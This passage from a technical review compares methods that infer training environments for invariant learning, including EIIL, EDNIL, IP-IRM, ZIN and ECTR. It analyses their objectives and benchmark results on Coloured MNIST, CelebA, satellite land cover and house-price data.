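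The loss is probably larger than the table shows. For each pair of reliabilities, the pooled training data have the same distribution whichever feature is invariant, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. The same procedure should therefore produce the same classifier, and only its test score should change. A classifier that follows shape and colour when they agree must follow shape in about 94% of disagreements to score 71% when shape is invariant. It would then score only about 15% when colour is invariant, but the table reports 57%. For the other pair of reliabilities, the corresponding figures are 13% and 40%, and ERM's results are inconsistent in the same way. The experiments must have differed in more than the test data, perhaps in how the final model was selected, but the paper does not explain this.

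### Reference models restricted to a known shortcut

If people know the shortcut, they can build a reference model that uses only that feature, so it no longer matters what a network learns first. This is why the hand-coded colour classifier of Creager and colleagues worked at every level of label noise. In language inference, Chen and colleagues used a model that had access only to features such as the fraction of words two sentences share. EIIL gained almost nothing in that experiment, though, so a reference model that relies only on the shortcut is not sufficient.

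The approach also requires knowing which features may be spurious, which environment inference is supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who can compute an image's colour could form the agreement split directly. A restricted model is more useful for a feature such as word overlap, where it can learn from the data how much overlap goes with which label, but it can't reveal a shortcut that its designers left out. A listed feature may also carry legitimate information, since two sentences may share many words because one follows from the other. The resulting split would then teach the invariant learner to discard that information as well.

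### Choosing a reference model by its validation gap

Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model by how much its accuracy drops on shifted validation data, which need not match the test distribution exactly. This avoids having to decide in advance what kind of feature is spurious, as the other methods require. They do not test the idea.

On Coloured MNIST with 5% label noise, this rule would choose a colour classifier, whose accuracy drops by 75 points, over a shape classifier, whose accuracy does not drop. The colour classifier is the right reference model even though ERM would not learn it. The candidates must include such a model, so one could train several candidates with generalized cross-entropy or XRM and use the shifted data to choose between them. If no candidate's accuracy drops, there is no sign that environment inference is needed. Checking for a drop would also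 guard against discarding an easy feature that is invariant.

Memorization can produce a misleading gap. On the standard task, a network that relies on shape but has memorized its training set would fall from 100% accuracy in training to at most 75% in testing, whether or not the colours shift. Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution is therefore a better baseline than training accuracy. A constant classifier, such as the one selected on CivilComments, would show no gap unless the class proportions changed.

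Twenty shifted examples would be enough to detect a 75-point drop in accuracy, because the standard error would be at most about 11 points. However, the same data might be more useful for retraining the network's last layer. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small set of examples with known environments is enough to do this and reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy, without inferring any environments.

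## Partitions that are re-inferred during training

EIIL splits the data once, against a fixed reference model. REIIL updates the reference model several times, but it also finishes splitting before the invariant learner starts training. One could instead drop the reference model and keep recomputing the split against the invariant learner as it trains. Creager and colleagues tried this by alternating updates to the classifier and the environment assignments, much as in training a generative adversarial network, but found no empirical benefit. In a footnote, they mention optimization difficulties and the conceptual problem that the classifier should be invariant across every partition found during training, not just the latest one.

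### Alternating updates

Ye and colleagues (2021) made this kind of contest into a method, adversarial invariant learning, in which the classifier minimizes an invariance objective and the split changes to maximize it. With EIIL's soft assignments, one can work out what such a contest leads to. The problem is

$$\min_\Phi \max_q \; \sum_e \tilde R^e + \lambda \sum_e \left|\frac{\partial \tilde R^e}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}.$$

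For a given classifier, the soft losses add up to the pooled loss, and the largest possible penalty is the average of $|g_i|$, which the error split attains. With two classes, $|g_i| = (1-p_i)\,|f_i|$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The problem therefore reduces to

$$\min_\Phi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\ell_i + \lambda\,(1-p_i)\,|f_i|\Big].$$

The objective no longer depends on environments, so it is ERM with a different loss. At any level of confidence, this loss penalizes a wrong prediction more than a correct one. On Coloured MNIST, colour is right more often than shape in the pooled data, so when the two disagree, the best output either follows colour or is zero. A larger $\lambda$ only pushes more outputs to zero, so an exact solution would never prefer shape.

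Real training might not reach this solution, but the same problem occurs in the individual rounds. If the classifier starts by relying on colour, training on its worst split moves it to shape, and training on the worst split for shape moves it back to colour. Requiring invariance across both partitions stops the cycling but rules out both features. EIIL avoids this by stopping after one round, which works if the first classifier used the spurious feature.

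### Keeping every partition

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature*, do keep all the partitions, but for a different purpose. Their method, IP-IRM (iterative partition-based invariant risk minimization), trains a feature extractor $\phi$ on images without labels. It uses a contrastive loss, which is low when two altered copies of one image have similar features and different images have dissimilar ones. Write $\mathcal{L}_k(\phi, P)$ for this loss within subset $k$ of partition $P$. The method alternates between two steps:

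$$\min_\phi \sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \Big[\mathcal{L}_k(\phi,P) + \lambda_1 \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_k(\phi,P)\|^2\Big],$$

$$P^* = \arg\max_P \sum_{k=1}^{2} \Big[\mathcal{L}_k(\phi,P) + \lambda_2 \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_k(\phi,P)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1, on the similarities between features, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every partition found so far. Each round adds $P^*$ to this set. All the images start in one subset, so the first round is ordinary self-supervised training. The current feature extractor replaces the reference model.

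Unlike in EIIL, the loss term in IP-IRM affects which split is best, because it compares each image only with others in its subset, and grouping similar images makes them harder to tell apart. For example, a partition might separate red images from green ones, and training across it should then confine colour to its own part of the features.

Colour remains available to later classifiers, so accumulating partitions does not necessarily deprive them of useful features. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the procedure converges to features that represent each property in a separate part. They compare these features with those of other unsupervised methods on measures of disentanglement. These scores are not comparable with EIIL's test accuracies, because someone still has to decide which properties a classifier may use.

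### A network with one head per environment

EDNIL (environment diversification with multi-head neural network for invariant learning) returns to labelled data. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, replace the reference model with a network that has a shared encoder $\Psi$ and one output head $f^e$ for each environment. Every head predicts the label, and an example belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

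$$P(e \mid x,y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'}\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. The network minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- The diversification loss, $-\sum_i w_i \max_e \log P(e \mid x_i,y_i)$, improves the best head for each example and worsens the others. The weight $w_i$ is larger in smaller environments.
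- The label independence loss penalizes mutual information between environment and label. It rules out the split by class, in which one head always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1.
- The invariance preserving loss is the variance, across environments, of the current invariant learner's loss.

Training alternates between updating this network and updating an IRM learner. To limit the damage from poor early splits, the learner weights each environment by its confidence, the average of $P(e \mid x,y)$ over the examples assigned to it. With two environments, this average lies between 0.5 and 1, so neither environment can have more than twice the other's weight. If both are equally unreliable, the weights are equal and give no protection.

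On Coloured MNIST, one head could learn that red means label 1 and the other that red means label 0. Exactly one head would then predict each image's label correctly, and the environments would be the agreement split. But two heads that read shape in opposite ways would do just as well on the diversification loss and would keep the labels balanced too. Only the invariance preserving loss distinguishes the two solutions. It favours the split by colour if the invariant learner already uses shape, and the split by shape if the learner uses colour. The result therefore depends on which feature each network learns early in training.

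Before the alternation begins, Huang and colleagues train the encoder and one head with ERM. They report that EDNIL is less sensitive than EIIL to the choice of this ERM model, and that it consistently outperformed existing methods, including EIIL, on Adult-Confounded, Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They chose every method's hyperparameters on held-out training data. The XRM comparison showed that EIIL does poorly without shifted validation data, so this way of choosing hyperparameters may account for part of EDNIL's lead.

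### Why pooled data are not enough

*ZIN* proves that no procedure can identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels alone without a further assumption. Its counterexample pairs standard Coloured MNIST with a variant, MCOLOR, in which colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once pooled, the two datasets have the same distribution, like versions A and B earlier, although the invariant feature is shape in Coloured MNIST and colour in MCOLOR. The theorem extends this to other distributions. For each, the proof constructs a second data-generating process that yields the same pooled data but has different invariant features.

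The experiment's test accuracies are close to what the argument predicts. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, test (%) | MCOLOR, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| EIIL | 67.2 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 0.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.0 |
| IRM, supplied environments | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |
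| ERM on the invariant feature only | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |

Only IRM with the supplied environments does well on both. The theorem still applies when the partition is recomputed during training, because the partition still depends on the same inputs and labels. EIIL assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. EDNIL instead makes an assumption about the order in which the networks learn features.

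### Partitions from auxiliary information

ZIN, the method that gives the paper its name, puts the assumption into extra data. It requires auxiliary information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments from this information alone. With $a$ for the auxiliary information, $\omega$ for a classifier shared by all environments and $\omega_k$ for a separate one fitted to environment $k$, the objective is

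$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier. It is zero when the shared classifier is the best one in every environment. ZIN chooses the partition to maximize these gaps for the current representation, so it needs no reference model. It can't form an error split unless the auxiliary information reveals which examples the model gets wrong.

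With $v$ for the invariant features and $H$ for conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, the guarantee needs two conditions:

$$H(y \mid v, \rho(a)) = H(y \mid v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(y \mid z_j) - H(y \mid z_j, \rho(a)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for each spurious feature } z_j \text{ and some } \rho.$$

The first condition is that no partition makes the invariant features look unstable, and the second is that each spurious feature is exposed by at least one partition. *ZIN* proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for its objective, under some technical assumptions. The first condition rules out auxiliary information that is a direct cause or effect of the label. It also fails if the partition can depend on the label or give every example its own assignment, as in EIIL. This agrees with the calculation above for unrestricted alternation.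 EIIL need not fail, however, because it optimizes its assignments against one frozen model, not against every candidate classifier.

A synthetic test compared the methods on data from two time periods, with time as the auxiliary information. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first period and less often in the second. The table orders the settings by how much more reliable the spurious feature is, on average, than the invariant feature before noise is added to them.

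| Spurious / invariant feature matches the label | ERM, worst test accuracy (%) | EIIL (%) | ZIN (%) | IRM, true periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% / 90% | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| 90% / 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| 85% / 80% | 25.8 | 49.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 95% / 90% | 23.4 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| 90% / 80% | 15.1 | 56.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| 95% / 80% | 7.6 | 59.4 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

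Going down the table, EIIL improves steadily relative to ERM, from 40 points below it to 52 points above. EIIL does worse than ERM where the invariant feature is the better predictor, for the reason given earlier. In every row, ZIN is within a point of IRM given the true periods.

ZIN's advantage on real data depends on the auxiliary information. In one task, the target is whether a celebrity in CelebA is smiling, and gender is the spurious feature. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one facial annotation as auxiliary information, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM reached 47.6%, EIIL 50.5% and IRM with gender labels 75.0%. One of the seven annotations is high cheekbones, which a smile may well produce. If so, the annotation is an effect of the label and violates the first condition, but ZIN with all seven annotations still did better than ERM.

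A second task was to recognize land cover types in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. EIIL reached 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary information but only 62.5% with climate variables, which violate the condition because they help predict land cover directly.

### EIIL as a baseline in 2026

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind IP-IRM, use several of the same tasks in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*. Their method, ECTR, trains a second network to give more weight to difficult examples within each environment, and uses the same weights in the loss and in the invariance penalty. The penalty is the average absolute gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier. If the environments are unknown, a third network infers them from auxiliary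 information and keeps updating them to maximize the penalty.

The comparison groups ERM, EIIL, ZIN and this version of ECTR as methods evaluated without environment labels, but the four do not have the same information. ZIN and ECTR receive auxiliary variables for their partitions, and EIIL does not. The results are means over three runs.

| Method | House prices, worst squared error | Smiling, worst accuracy (%) | Land cover in Africa, accuracy (%) | Income, worst accuracy (%) |
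|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.642 | 47.1 | 58.4 | 78.5 |
| EIIL | 0.931 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 69.9 |
| ZIN | 0.518 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 78.7 |
| ECTR, inferred environments | 0.457 | 71.2 | 63.8 | 81.2 |

Minimax-TV (2024) and OOD-TV-Minimax (2025), later methods related to ZIN that use total-variation penalties, scored between ZIN and ECTR on each of these measures that the paper reports for them.

EIIL improves on ERM by about two points on two of the tasks and does much worse on the other two. The income task uses the census data without the reversed correlation of Adult-Confounded. ERM already does well there, so EIIL probably discards features that the classifier needs.

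ZIN's experiments showed the same failure on house prices, with a worst error of 1.39 for EIIL and 0.67 for ERM. Giving EIIL the year of construction, which ZIN uses as auxiliary information, did not help. For regression, EIIL splits the data by whether the reference model's prediction is too high or too low. This makes even an invariant feature's relation to the price differ between environments, so the penalty may discourage any useful prediction.

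EIIL looks better on images. On a version of Coloured MNIST, it reached 82.4%, compared with 79.5% for IRM with environment labels, 95.0% for ZIN and 96.6% for ECTR. Shape alone cannot exceed 75% on the standard task, so this version must have less label noise, and its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. ZIN and ECTR also received the average colour of each image as auxiliary information, which here describes the spurious feature. On NICO, which contains photographs of vehicles and animals in varied contexts, EIIL scored 69.6% and 86.5%, ahead of IRM with context labels (65.5% and 76.1%) and behind ZIN (73.7% and 87.3%).

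To check whether ECTR's inferred environments matter, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the auxiliary information between examples in a separate five-run study. On house prices, the average squared error rose from 0.41 to 0.51. On the income task, accuracy was 84.4% with or without shuffling, so ECTR's lead there can't come from informative environments.
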